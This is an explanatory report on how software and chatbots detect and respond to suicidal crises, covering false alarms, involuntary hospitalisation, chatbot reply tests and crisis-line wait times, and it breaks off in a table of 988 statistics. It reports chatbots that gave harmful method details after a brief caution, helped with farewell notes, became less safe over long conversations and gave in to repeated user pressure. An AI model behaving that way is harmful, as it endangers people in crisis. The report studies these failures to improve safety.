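Supportiv, a US company, runs anonymous group chats that a trained moderator watches while software flags possible suicide risk. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (2026) analysed 169,181 of these chats from 2024. In 81% of the cases that moderators classified as active ideation, the software flagged a possible risk before the moderator asked whether the person wanted to kill themselves right now. On average, the moderator asked this 71 seconds after the flag.

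Those 71 seconds include the time moderators took to read the conversation and type the question. The moderators could also see the flags and were supposed to respond to them, so the figure doesn't measure how much faster software recognises a crisis than a person does. The study can't show how long the software took to recognise the crisis either, because timing starts at the flag and not at the first sign of risk. The software missed 12.5% of the people whom moderators judged to have suicidal thoughts. All the researchers are current or former Supportiv employees.

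The audit of Ash in *Beyond Simulations* allows a similar estimate. A language model searched the conversations for possible suicide risk or self-injury. Ash's own safety classifier had already flagged 456 of the conversations the model picked out. Clinicians read the rest and confirmed a risk in 80. Even if all 456 flags were right, the classifier caught about 85% of the risky conversations found this way.

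In 77 of the 80 conversations that the classifier missed, the chatbot still gave the user crisis resources. The other three involved self-injury without suicidal intent. Because the two systems can miss different things, using both reduces the chance that a crisis goes unnoticed. But only the user sees the chatbot's message. If a company relied on the classifier to alert a person, nobody else would have learned of those 80 conversations.

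### When harmless information hides a crisis

Extra information in a message can make a crisis harder for software to recognise. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai evaluated ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's tool for health questions, in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* called the study the tool's first independent safety review. The researchers tested each scenario in 16 variations, changing details such as the patient's race or gender and whether the patient played down the symptoms.

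In Health Tech World's *ChatGPT Health ‘could feasibly lead to unnecessary harm and death’, expert warns*, Ramaswamy described one scenario in which a 27-year-old patient disclosed suicidal thoughts. A banner with crisis services appeared consistently when the patient described only his symptoms. When the researchers added normal laboratory results and left his words unchanged, the banner appeared in none of 16 attempts.

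heise online's *ChatGPT Health* reports that the banner worked reliably for vague, passive statements but usually failed when a patient gave a concrete plan along with normal laboratory values. This is the reverse of the pattern in CRADLE-Dialogue, where models recognised explicit statements most easily. The laboratory results may have made the message look like a routine medical question, although the test can't establish the cause. Sixteen attempts at one scenario also show that the banner can fail, but not how often it fails for real users.

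The study's best-known finding is that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of more than half of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) criticises this figure because it comes from variations of four scenarios about asthma and diabetes, and because the test made the chatbot answer with a single letter and forbade follow-up questions. In the paper's test of five other models on one asthma case, three recommended emergency care in at most 24% of attempts when they had to choose a letter, but in every attempt when they could answer freely. Across the original study's 60 scenarios, however, answering freely did not improve the results.

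That criticism applies only partly to the banner, which either appears or doesn't. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested neither the banner nor ChatGPT Health itself. The single-message format still matters for timing, because in a real conversation ChatGPT Health might have asked a question and shown the banner after the patient's answer, which would be a one-message delay rather than a complete failure.

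### Using earlier conversations

An ambiguous message may be clear to someone who has read earlier conversations. One Ash user had explained a private code in which symbols stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and colours for the level of risk. According to *Beyond Simulations*, the safety classifier missed later messages written only in this code because they did not explicitly mention suicide or self-harm. A detector with access to the explanation might have understood them.

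Glasner and colleagues gave the Sona chatbot's crisis detector the full transcript of the latest conversation, along with a history made up of summaries of up to five earlier conversations, stored facts about the user and a record of past alerts. To measure how much this history helps, researchers could run the same detector with and without it and compare how many messages it needs to recognise a crisis. They would first have to redesign Sona, because its detector runs only after a conversation ends. Recognition is therefore delayed for as long as the person keeps writing after the first sign of risk, however accurate the detector is.

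Repeated signs of risk within a conversation may also help software recognise a crisis. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looked for signs of psychological risk in 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations. A sign that appeared in one reply was more likely than usual to appear in the next, and different signs tended to occur together. The paper concludes that a single detection is not enough evidence of harm, but repeated detections add information. The study covered only chatbot replies, so the same may not be true of users' messages. Waiting for a second sign could also take half an hour if someone writes as slowly as Joanne.

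A person who wrote about suicide in March may be well in May, and a detector that gave the earlier conversation too much weight would keep raising alarms about them. To prevent this, Glasner and colleagues required some evidence of risk in the latest conversation before Sona's detector could send an alert. Under this rule, someone who described a suicide plan yesterday but talks only about work today will not trigger a new alert.

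## How many false alarms come with early warning, and what harm do they do?

Few chatbot users are in a suicidal crisis in any given week, so even accurate software can raise more false alarms than correct ones. The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on what happens next. An unneeded question from a chatbot does little harm, but some people describe lasting damage from an unwanted police visit or hospital stay.

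### Why an earlier alert is a weaker one

Detection software typically scores each conversation, and its developers choose the threshold for raising an alarm. Joanne's ambiguous remark at 11:52 about not being here any more might get a moderate score, and her explicit message at 12:10 a high one. To flag her at 11:52, the developers have to lower the threshold, and the software will then also flag people who make similar remarks because they want to move house.

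Two measures describe the trade-off. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of people showing signs of a crisis whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so among a million users, 1,500 would show them and 998,500 would not. The table assumes a sensitivity of 90%.

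| | Specificity of 99% | Specificity of 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | About 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 12% | About 57% |

People who show no signs of a suicidal crisis outnumber those who do by more than 600 to one, so an error rate of 1% produces many false alarms. For a service with 900 million weekly users, that would be about 9 million false alarms a week.

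Finding the last few people adds many false alarms. Suppose the developers lower the threshold so that sensitivity rises from 90% to 98% and specificity falls from 99.9% to 99%. The software would find 120 more people and raise about 9,000 more false alarms, or 75 for each extra person found.

These error rates are hypothetical, and real ones may be worse. Sword Health's detector raised a false alarm in 15% of the safe conversations in its test. At that rate, fewer than 1% of its flags among these million users would be correct. It should raise false alarms less often in practice, because a chat about homework is easier to recognize as safe than a simulated conversation with a patient.

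Some of the false alarms would also be about people who need help. The calculation counts an alarm as false if the person shows no explicit signs of planning or intent, even if they wish not to wake up tomorrow.

If a system wrongly flagged 1% of users each week at random, it would flag about 41% of users at least once in a year. In practice, it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as crime novelists and nurses.

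### A correct flag does not predict an attempt

Software that flags Joanne at 12:10 has correctly recognised what she wrote, but predicting whether she will attempt suicide is much harder. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of programs designed to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records. In the studies that followed patients over time, the programs classed more than half of the people who later died by suicide or harmed themselves as low risk.

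The positive likelihood ratio measures how much a flag should change an estimate of someone's risk:

Likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

Odds after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The imaginary detector with 99% specificity has a ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.01, or 90. Spittal and colleagues found pooled ratios of only 6.5 to 9.9 for predicting suicide and self-harm. They also worked out what a ratio of 10 would mean for different groups over a year.

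| Group and outcome | Risk before a flag | Risk after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| General population, suicide | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| People discharged after self-harm, suicide | 2% | 17% |
| People discharged after self-harm, further self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Self-harm is harder to predict over a shorter period because fewer people harm themselves within it. Even with a ratio of 20, a flag on someone leaving a psychiatric hospital would correctly predict self-harm 58% of the time over a year, but only 30% over four weeks. A company deciding whether to send help tonight needs a prediction for the next few hours, which is a much shorter period still.

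Spittal and colleagues conclude that these programs are no better than the older questionnaires and too inaccurate to screen for suicide risk or to decide who gets treatment. *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data*, a 2024 review of 104 studies, reports more favorable results. In the 46 studies that reported how many of the people flagged had the predicted outcome, the average was 41%, with a range from 2% to 100%. But the review also covers predictions of suicidal thoughts, which are far more common than attempts. The share of correct flags will also be much higher if researchers build a sample in which half the people have attempted suicide than it would be in ordinary use.

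None of this research tested software on chatbot conversations. What a person writes in a chat may predict their risk that night better than years of medical records do, although people who write about a plan often don't act on it.

### What schools have learned from monitoring students

American schools have for years used software to check millions of students for signs of suicide risk, according to RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024). Gaggle, one of the largest suppliers, scans what students write on school accounts and alerts staff to possible self-harm, violence and other problems.

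In Lawrence, Kansas, nearly two-thirds of 1,200 Gaggle alerts over ten months were non-issues, according to WUSF's *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested* (2025). The false alarms included more than 200 homework assignments. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those students may have been in real danger, but the totals don't show how many.

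The response to an alert can do far more harm than the alert itself. WUSF also reports that police arrested a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee after Gaggle flagged her joke about killing people. Her family's lawsuit alleges that officials strip-searched her and kept her in a juvenile detention centre overnight. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the system properly, and that he wished the school had treated the joke as a teachable moment.

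Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) says the company made 26,855 emergency phone calls to schools in the 2024–25 school year, sent 455,348 less urgent alerts and helped to save 1,088 lives. Even by the company's count, that is about one life for every 25 emergency calls. According to the RAND essay, which TIME also published, researchers had not studied how many at-risk students such programs miss or what happens to students after an alert.

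### Police visits and hospital stays

People in crisis describe different kinds of encounters with the police. *Developing Community Co-designed Scenario-Based Training for Police Mental Health Crisis Response* cites a study in which most people with mental illness said officers had treated them fairly in recent encounters. Police had also used force on most of them at some point, and a third considered it excessive. In *Racialised experience of detention under the Mental Health Act*, a 2025 study of people detained in hospital, participants found it distressing and embarrassing when police arrived unexpectedly, and felt like criminals.

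*The Problem With 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 210 people in the United States who had been through a mental health crisis. Of the 86 who had reached a crisis hotline, 17 said the contact had led to an emergency response. The police were involved in nine of those cases. Eleven of the 17 found the response helpful and 12 found it harmful, so at least six found it both.

Consent seems to have made a large difference. Five of the 17 had not agreed to the response, five called it very unhelpful and five reported a trauma reaction to it. These may well be the same five people, because the three counts also match in every subgroup of the survey. But 17 people is a tiny sample, and the researchers recruited partly through their own networks. About half of the respondents were transgender, and one of the funders, the hotline Trans Lifeline, opposes emergency responses without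 consent.

Stronger evidence on hospital stays comes from a study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, described in Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025). Each case goes to the next available emergency doctor, so which doctor a patient sees is close to random. Some doctors involuntarily hospitalised 64% of the people they assessed, and others 93%. The researchers compared the patients of stricter and more lenient doctors to estimate the effect of the hospital stay itself on people about whom doctors would disagree, who made up about 43% of those assessed.

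In these judgement-call cases, an involuntary stay raised the risk of death by suicide or overdose within three months by 1.0 percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1%. The risk of being charged with a violent crime rose by 2.6 percentage points, from 3.3%. Hospitalised patients also earned less afterwards, and more of them used a homeless shelter for the first time. The researchers found no significant improvement in whether people took their medication or attended outpatient care.

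The result covers one county, and it doesn't apply to people whom nearly every doctor would admit. It matters for early warning because lowering the threshold for an alert mostly adds uncertain cases. If those people are hospitalized involuntarily, some may be worse off than if nobody had noticed them.

### Alerts to parents

A parent who receives an alert may be the right person to help, or may be contributing to the child's distress. Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, surveyed 217 parents who had recently received an alert from MMGuardian, an app that monitors children's phones. About a third first learned from the alert that their child might be at risk. Most talked to their child and told the child they loved them, and 62% said the alert had improved their relationship overall.

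But about a quarter thought it had damaged their child's trust in them. Nearly a third restricted the child's use of a phone or other device, which a teenager may experience as punishment for having suicidal thoughts. These parents had received an average of about 15 such alerts each. The survey can't show how many were false alarms, because Burke and colleagues excluded parents who were not worried by the latest alert. They also didn't ask the children, who may have seen things differently.

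Families who subscribe to a monitoring app and answer a survey about suicide probably include few of the most dangerous homes. Serious conflict with parents is a warning sign in adolescents, so some alerts will go to the person the teenager has just argued with. For a child who has a violent parent or is hiding their sexuality at home, an alert could create a new danger. OpenAI's notice to a trusted contact leaves out the conversation, which limits what it reveals, but a worried relative will still ask what is wrong.

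### People who stop disclosing

Some people don't ask for help because they fear the response. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (Aubel, Lund and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which about two in five US adults worried that contacting 988 might bring the police, force them into a hospital, leave them with a bill they couldn't pay or let other people find out. In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* (2026), young adults said they kept suicidal thoughts even from their therapists because they didn't know what would happen next. Some of the people Leigh and colleagues interviewed avoided hotlines, and others chose their words carefully to avoid an emergency response.

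These studies show that people hold back, but they don't measure how many would speak if the rules changed. That number matters a great deal for early warning. In the example above, a lower threshold increased the number of people found from 1,350 to 1,470. If the extra interventions led just over 8% of people in crisis to stop writing about suicide, the software would find no more people than before and would still produce the 9,000 extra false alarms.

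Most people accept some kinds of emergency response. Aubel and colleagues asked 250 Californian adults what would matter to them when deciding whether to contact 988. Of these, 71% said it was very important that mental health professionals would go to someone at imminent risk, and 62% said it was very important that the person wouldn't be taken to jail.

### Where to set the threshold

The argument for a low threshold is that a missed crisis can end in death, while most people recover from a false alarm. OpenAI used this reasoning when it accepted that some of its alerts to parents would be mistaken. Crisis centres in the 988 network must send emergency help to a person they judge to be at imminent risk if gentler attempts fail, even without the person's consent.

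Trans Lifeline, by contrast, does not call emergency services for a caller in danger unless the caller asks. Its *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* defends this policy on grounds of trust. *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* (Jungco, 2025) reports that Shelby Rowe, a suicide prevention expert, warned that human moderation of chats would also raise privacy concerns. If only 12% of flags are right, nearly nine in ten of the people whose conversations reviewers open have shown no explicit sign of planning suicide.

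Too many alerts can also hide the urgent ones, because a reviewer who has dismissed hundreds of essays in a row may dismiss a real crisis too. The Lawrence Journal-World reported that the Kansas district's older filter had produced 546,572 keyword detections for review since Gaggle's launch there. A district official said most were false because the filter couldn't determine context.

Both sides have a point, and simple arithmetic shows why one threshold can't satisfy them. Let p be the chance that a flag is right, B the good that a response does when the flag is right, and C the harm it does when the flag is wrong. The response does more good than harm on average if

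p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a mistaken question does a thousandth as much harm as a well-timed one does good, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crisis is above about 0.1%. If a mistaken police visit does half as much harm as a justified one does good, sending police is worthwhile only when the chance is above about 33%. A flag that is right 12% of the time would then justify the question but not the police visit. These estimates of benefit and harm are guesses, and intervening can even do more harm than good when the flag is right. If the Allegheny result holds elsewhere, greater certainty that a flag is right would not justify an involuntary hospital stay in the judgement-call cases.

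### Matching the response to the evidence

A graded response starts with the least harmful step and uses the person's answer as further evidence. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that does this. If its software detects a possible risk, the chatbot tells the student it is concerned about serious harm and asks whether it has understood correctly. A student who says yes then chooses what is happening from a short list. If the problem is severe, the chatbot asks how severe it is, directs the student to a hotline and helps write a safety plan, while the system alerts school staff by email and text.

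Asking each flagged person one question can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose that, of the 11,335 people flagged at 99% specificity, 80% of those with explicit signs answer yes, and 5% of the others do. That would leave 1,080 correct flags and about 500 false ones, raising the share of correct flags from 12% to 68%. At that point, no one outside the conversation would have been told about the other 9,756 people.

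Asking about suicide has drawbacks too. Burke and colleagues say it is a mistake to believe that asking can cause suicidal thoughts, but some hotline users told Leigh and colleagues that safety questions had derailed the conversation, and one said they might hang up on those calls. A chatbot that asked about suicide after every sad remark would probably teach people to avoid the subject.

The larger problem is that some people in danger will say no. In the example, 270 of the 1,350 do, like the psychiatric patients who denied suicidal thoughts shortly before they died. Alongside has a clinician read the chat within 24 hours of a denial. That will catch some slow crises but is far too late for those that last only minutes.

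## What can the chatbot itself do in the first minutes?

A chatbot's reply is the only help that is sure to reach a person in crisis within seconds. The chatbot can ask about suicide, withhold dangerous information, suggest ways to get through the next hour and direct the person to someone who can help. Research on people in crisis provides some support for these steps, but tests of chatbots have scored only the content of replies and haven't measured what people did after reading them.

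The chatbot answers Joanne, the invented user, whether or not software has flagged her conversation. Every other kind of help depends on a further step by software or a person. In the six minutes between her decision at 12:25 and her last message, the chatbot's replies may be the only outside influence on her.

But chatbots usually write only in reply to a message, so once Joanne stops writing, the chatbot can do nothing more for her. If it waits for clearer signs before asking about suicide, it may never be able to ask.

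### Asking about suicide

When Joanne writes at 11:52 that it would be easier not to be here any more, asking her directly about suicide would show what she means. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that asking in clinical settings doesn't cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. It also cites a 2020 review in which interventions that directly addressed suicide reduced both attempts and deaths. This research is older than today's chatbots, and a course of treatment involves far more than one question.

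Chatbots often detect a risk but don't ask about it. Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, simulated 90 conversations in which one language model played a user and another (GPT-4o, GPT-5.0 or Gemini 3) replied. Three clinicians rated each conversation using VERA-MH, a set of criteria for safe replies to people at risk of suicide. They faulted the chatbot in only 1.5% of their detection ratings for missing a possible risk, but in 53% of their follow-up ratings for not establishing whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

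The clinicians were all experienced and worked for Spring Health, which developed VERA-MH. They were unanimous on about three-quarters of the ratings. When two of them disagreed about a reply, the most common split was between best practice and a high potential for harm.

Mpathic, a paid adviser to leading AI developers, found a similar weakness in May 2026. Fifty licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, to test six models. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, the models generally handled explicit risk better than subtle signs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score. GPT-5.2 was the best at avoiding harmful replies, but GeekWire reported that the evaluators didn't always find it proactive enough. A model that scores well for avoiding harm can still fail to explore a remark like Joanne's at 11:52.

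### Refusing information and creating distance

OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models not to give instructions for self-harm. The argument for refusing draws on means restriction, which makes it harder for people to get something they could use in a suicide attempt. One objection is that people would switch to another method.

Many people don't seem to switch methods easily. Deisenhammer, Kuen and colleagues interviewed 130 people shortly after a suicide attempt (*Stability in the choice of method*). They found that 63% had considered only one method during the crisis, while 27% had used a different method from the one they first had in mind. People were more likely to keep to one method if the crisis had lasted an hour or less. An obstacle to that method may therefore matter most in the fastest crises, when other help has the least time to arrive. But the study recorded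 what survivors remembered considering, and did not test whether an obstacle would have stopped them.

A chatbot's refusal to answer is a weaker obstacle than physical distance from a means of suicide, because the person may already know the answer or find it elsewhere. Some of the 26 survivors interviewed by Whiteside and colleagues said that noticing something they could use had triggered their attempt. This is a reason for the chatbot to ask early whether the person has anything nearby they might use, and to suggest moving away from it or giving it to someone else.

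In Bentley's test, 8 of 270 ratings (3%) recorded that the chatbot failed to suggest a safer place or distance from the means of suicide to a user at immediate risk. But clinicians judged fewer than one in five users to be at immediate risk, so the failure rate among users who needed this advice was probably closer to one in six.

How reliably a chatbot refuses depends on the model. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues sent 2,044 single messages from public mental health datasets to five models and had a language model score the replies. For messages about suicidal thoughts, the share of replies scored "harmful", the lowest rating, ranged from 0.35% for GPT-5 nano to 6.4% for Grok 4 Fast. Grok's harmful replies often began with a brief caution and then gave the details the person had asked for.

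All five models had trouble with indirect questions. People in distress may ask for facts about methods without mentioning how they feel. The models sometimes answered such questions neutrally, even when they could label the same message as a sign of crisis. The messages came without earlier conversation, which would sometimes have made the danger clearer.

Later models still show some of these faults. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer versions responded much better to users in obvious crisis. But Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that most models were too willing to help with fiction about suicide or with farewell notes, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Increasingly, a single reply both encouraged the user to seek support and supplied harmful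 material, so a hotline number doesn't show that a reply was safe.

There is little public evidence about the newest models. *Introducing CARE*, a test by the journaling app maker Rosebud, covers GPT-6 Astra but has only five single-message scenarios. Astra had critical failures in 18% of its 50 replies, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4.7 had none. Five scenarios are too few to rank the models, but the result is a reason not to assume that newer or more capable models are always safer.

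### Getting through the next hour

Strong suicidal intent tends to fade within a few hours, so a reply that helps someone wait could make a difference. Whiteside and colleagues designed a set of steps called "Stop, Drop, Roll" for sudden, overwhelming urges:

- Stop making major decisions for 24 to 48 hours, and until stress is lower.
- Drop the body's temperature, for example with cold water on the face, to calm the physical reaction.
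- Roll the eyes towards someone else's: find another person, make eye contact and ask them for distraction.

The steps draw on the interviews with survivors and on dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage intense emotions. Whiteside and colleagues have not tested whether the steps prevent attempts. They recommend practising the steps in advance, because intense emotion narrows attention and makes it harder to think. Someone who first reads them in a chat at the peak of a crisis may be unable to follow them. A chatbot could still offer one short instruction at a time, but the last step needs another person.

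Some survivors said they felt relieved or calm once they had decided to die. If Joanne's messages become calmer after 12:25, she may still be in danger. A chatbot that responds to tone might become less cautious at that point, so it should ask again whether she intends to act.

A safety plan also prepares someone for the hours when it is hardest to think. It lists the person's warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. People usually write one with a clinician before a crisis, and Whiteside and colleagues have included their steps in a modified version. Evidence about plans made calmly with a clinician may not apply to one written with a chatbot in the middle of a crisis. If Joanne already has a plan, the quickest way for the chatbot to help may be to ask her what the first step is and whether she can do it now.

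### Giving a number and naming a person

Advice to "seek help" leaves the person to work out whom to contact. Judd and colleagues tested OLMo-2-32b, an openly available model from 2025, and found that it almost always encouraged people to seek support but named a specific resource, such as a crisis line, in only 41% of its replies. In 15% of the relevant ratings from Bentley's test of better-known models, raters faulted the chatbot for not giving a valid 24-hour crisis service.

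Giving someone a correct crisis number may not be enough, because many people fear that a call will bring the police or a hospital stay. VERA-MH therefore also requires a chatbot to address whatever is keeping the person from using a crisis service, and Bentley and colleagues reported a serious failure to do so in 11.5% of ratings. If Joanne says she is afraid to call, the chatbot could ask what worries her, suggest texting and explain what a counsellor is likely to ask. It shouldn't promise that emergency help will be sent only with her consent, because a crisis line may send it without her consent if staff believe she is in imminent danger.

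These tests checked whether the reply included the number and dealt with the person's worries. They couldn't measure whether someone would then have called, which is what matters for getting a human involved.

A friend or relative may be easier to contact than a stranger. Nearly all the survivors in the Innsbruck interviews said they could have reached somebody, but few told anyone that they wished to die. A chatbot can make it easier to tell someone by asking who is awake or nearby and drafting the message. Joanne opened the conversation to get help with a text to a former partner, and the chatbot could write one to her sister just as quickly: "I'm having thoughts of suicide. Can you call me now?"

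In August 2025 OpenAI said it was exploring a way for users to message or call saved contacts with a single click, with suggested wording. The user would still have to choose whom to contact, and the obvious choice may be wrong if, for example, the crisis began with an argument with that person.

Whiteside and colleagues suggest that another person's presence, even on a screen, may also reduce the risk directly, because most suicides occur when people are alone. In Bentley's test, about 3% of ratings faulted the chatbot for failing to encourage a user at immediate risk to be with someone. As with the advice about distance from means, that percentage understates the failure rate among users at immediate risk.

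### Staying in the conversation

A chatbot can offer kind words and a helpline number and still give the person the impression that the conversation is over. To study this, Judd and colleagues asked 43 mental health professionals and trainees to play fictional clients in chats with OLMo-2-32b. Each chat was meant to have seven messages, and each one disclosed a new risk factor, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. The participants then recorded whether each reply acknowledged the risk, expressed empathy, offered help or invited the person to say more.

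Only 14% of the 829 replies invited the person to keep talking. By the seventh message, the model was about 16% as likely to do so as at the first. It was still responding to the disclosures, since it became more likely to acknowledge the risk over the same seven messages and expressed empathy almost every time.

Judd and colleagues interpret this as withdrawal from someone who discloses risk. But every extra message also added a risk factor, so the design can't separate the effect of disclosure from that of a longer conversation. A comparison with seven-message chats about ordinary problems could have shown whether the disclosures were the cause. The participants also followed a script, so they couldn't argue, go silent or leave after a cold reply, as a real person might.

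The result comes from a single model roughly comparable to the older GPT-4o mini, so it may not apply to today's leading chatbots. But Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues noticed a similar problem in GPT-4o mini itself, which often told people that it was sorry they felt this way, that it couldn't provide the help they needed and that they should see a professional. Such a reply contains nothing dangerous, but it gives a person who has just confided in the chatbot little reason to write again.

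People can end the conversation too. In a newer version of *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), simulated users stop when the chatbot seems unlikely to give them any more good information. Many of them left in apparent frustration. These users were language models following instructions, so their behaviour doesn't show how often real people leave. Letting them leave is still useful in a test, because a chatbot can't help someone who has left the conversation.

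### Why replies can get worse over hours

OpenAI has acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. In its example, ChatGPT gives a hotline number when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later it gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A person whose crisis lasts all night could therefore get the least reliable replies when they are in the most danger.

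One reason is that a language model writes each reply from the conversation so far, and it may use that text less well as the conversation gets longer. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) calls this problem context rot. An early message about suicide may then have too little influence on the answer to an apparently ordinary request three hours later.

A model that correctly refuses at first may also give in under repeated pressure from the user. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on health questions by suggesting answers over several turns. Models that had first declined to choose an answer later accepted wrong suggestions about as often as right ones, in some cases half the time. The study didn't test requests about suicide, which developers train models much more heavily to refuse.

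Broader comparisons also show chatbots doing better in short exchanges. Morrin cites an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which models performed worse over several turns than in a single turn. Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe* describes tests in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI did fairly well when a young user stated a problem explicitly in a very brief exchange. The testers still judged them unsafe for the full range of mental health conditions that affect young people.

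Developers' own tests suggest that they have reduced the problem. In October 2025, OpenAI published results for 40-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. According to Morrin, the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the messages accumulated, while the October version remained more stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the company estimated the updated model's reliability at over 95% in longer, more challenging conversations.

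OpenAI released a further update in May 2026, and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A rise from 40% to 60% and a rise from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements, but the first would leave 40% of replies unsafe and the second 10%.

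The same update lets ChatGPT use safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of serious risk. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. If Joanne closed the chat at 12:31 and opened a new one at 1:00, such a note could help the model understand an ambiguous request. OpenAI reported a 39% improvement in safe replies on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations.

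Most tests are still much shorter than the conversations that cause the most concern.

| Test | Length of each conversation | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | One message | How appropriate or harmful the reply was |
| Judd and colleagues | Seven messages from the user | Whether the reply acknowledged risk, showed empathy, offered help or invited more conversation |
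| Mpathic, in Axios | 10 to 15 turns | How well the model detected, interpreted and responded to risk |
| Bentley and colleagues | Up to 20 turns | Safety of the whole conversation |
| Transluce | About 20 messages on average | 14 kinds of helpful or harmful behaviour |
| Belli and colleagues | Up to 30 turns | Safety of the whole conversation |
| OpenAI, in Morrin | 40 turns | Share of desirable replies |

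Zane Shamblin's last conversation went on for hours, and Adam Raine's family alleges that he sent hundreds of messages a day. A 40-turn test can show whether a model's replies start to get worse, but not what they would be like after several hundred messages.

None of these tests followed real people in crisis, so they can't show whether a chatbot's reply prevents or delays a suicide attempt, or leads someone to call for help. A high score means the reply resembles what clinicians recommend, which is a reasonable standard until researchers can measure what happens to people.

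### Ending the conversation or continuing it

If replies become less safe over time, a company could end the conversation. In 2023, Microsoft temporarily limited the length of sessions with its Bing chatbot because longer ones were more likely to drift from the intended tone. A limit would prevent some of the worst late replies. It might also push a person who has been typing alone for hours to contact someone else.

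Morrin argues against assuming that abruptly ending a conversation is harmless. In psychotherapy, premature or therapist-imposed endings are associated with poorer outcomes. Research on crisis lines suggests that people often improve during a supportive conversation, and that an unplanned disconnection can interrupt their recovery. Morrin acknowledges that this evidence doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. The comparison with therapy is especially uncertain because people who leave treatment early may already have been doing worse.

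Ending the conversation also has practical drawbacks. A person cut off can open a new chat, where the model may know nothing about the crisis, or switch to a service with weaker safeguards. The company also loses its best source of information about whether the danger is growing. If Joanne's chat ended automatically at 12:25, nobody would see what she wrote at 12:31.

But continuing the conversation also has risks. A chatbot that is always available and sympathetic may take the place of people who could help in person, as Sophie Rottenberg's mother believes ChatGPT did. A conversation that the chatbot never ends can also keep someone awake through the night, when rest might help.

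A chatbot can refuse a dangerous request and keep talking to the person. It could explain why it refused, ask whether the person is safe, and keep the conversation focused on the next few minutes and on reaching someone. Ideally it would keep talking until a human helper had taken over. This seems better than ending the conversation suddenly, provided the safeguards keep working. If a company finds that its model becomes unsafe once a conversation passes a certain length, it should move the person to a safer model and pass on the important facts, rather than close the chat.

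Even a mild interruption may need careful design. ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, which is sensible advice for someone who has been discussing homework all evening, but a person who has just said they want to die could take it as a dismissal. Morrin proposes supervised experiments that compare ways of disengaging and measure their effects on people. These would start with low-risk studies, so the results might not apply to someone minutes from an attempt.

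## How fast do crisis lines answer, and how do they hand a person over to emergency help?

On average, a call to the US 988 Lifeline reaches a counsellor in about half a minute. Texts and chats usually take longer, and in September 2025 the average wait for texts was nine minutes. When someone is at imminent risk, the counsellor first tries to agree with them on a way to keep them safe, and sends emergency services if that fails. The Lifeline's national statistics don't show how long those services take to arrive.

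### How long people wait

GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), from the office that audits US federal programmes for Congress, has national figures up to September 2025.

| | Average wait, September 2025 | Lowest and highest monthly average since July 2022 | Reached a counsellor | Disconnected first | Average conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 34 seconds | 31 to 39 seconds | 90% | 10% | 14 minutes |
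| Texts | 9 min 8 s | 44 s to 12 min 47 s | 95% | 5% | 53 minutes |
| Chats | 4 min 45 s | 27 s to 4 min 45 s | 77% | 23% | 30 minutes |

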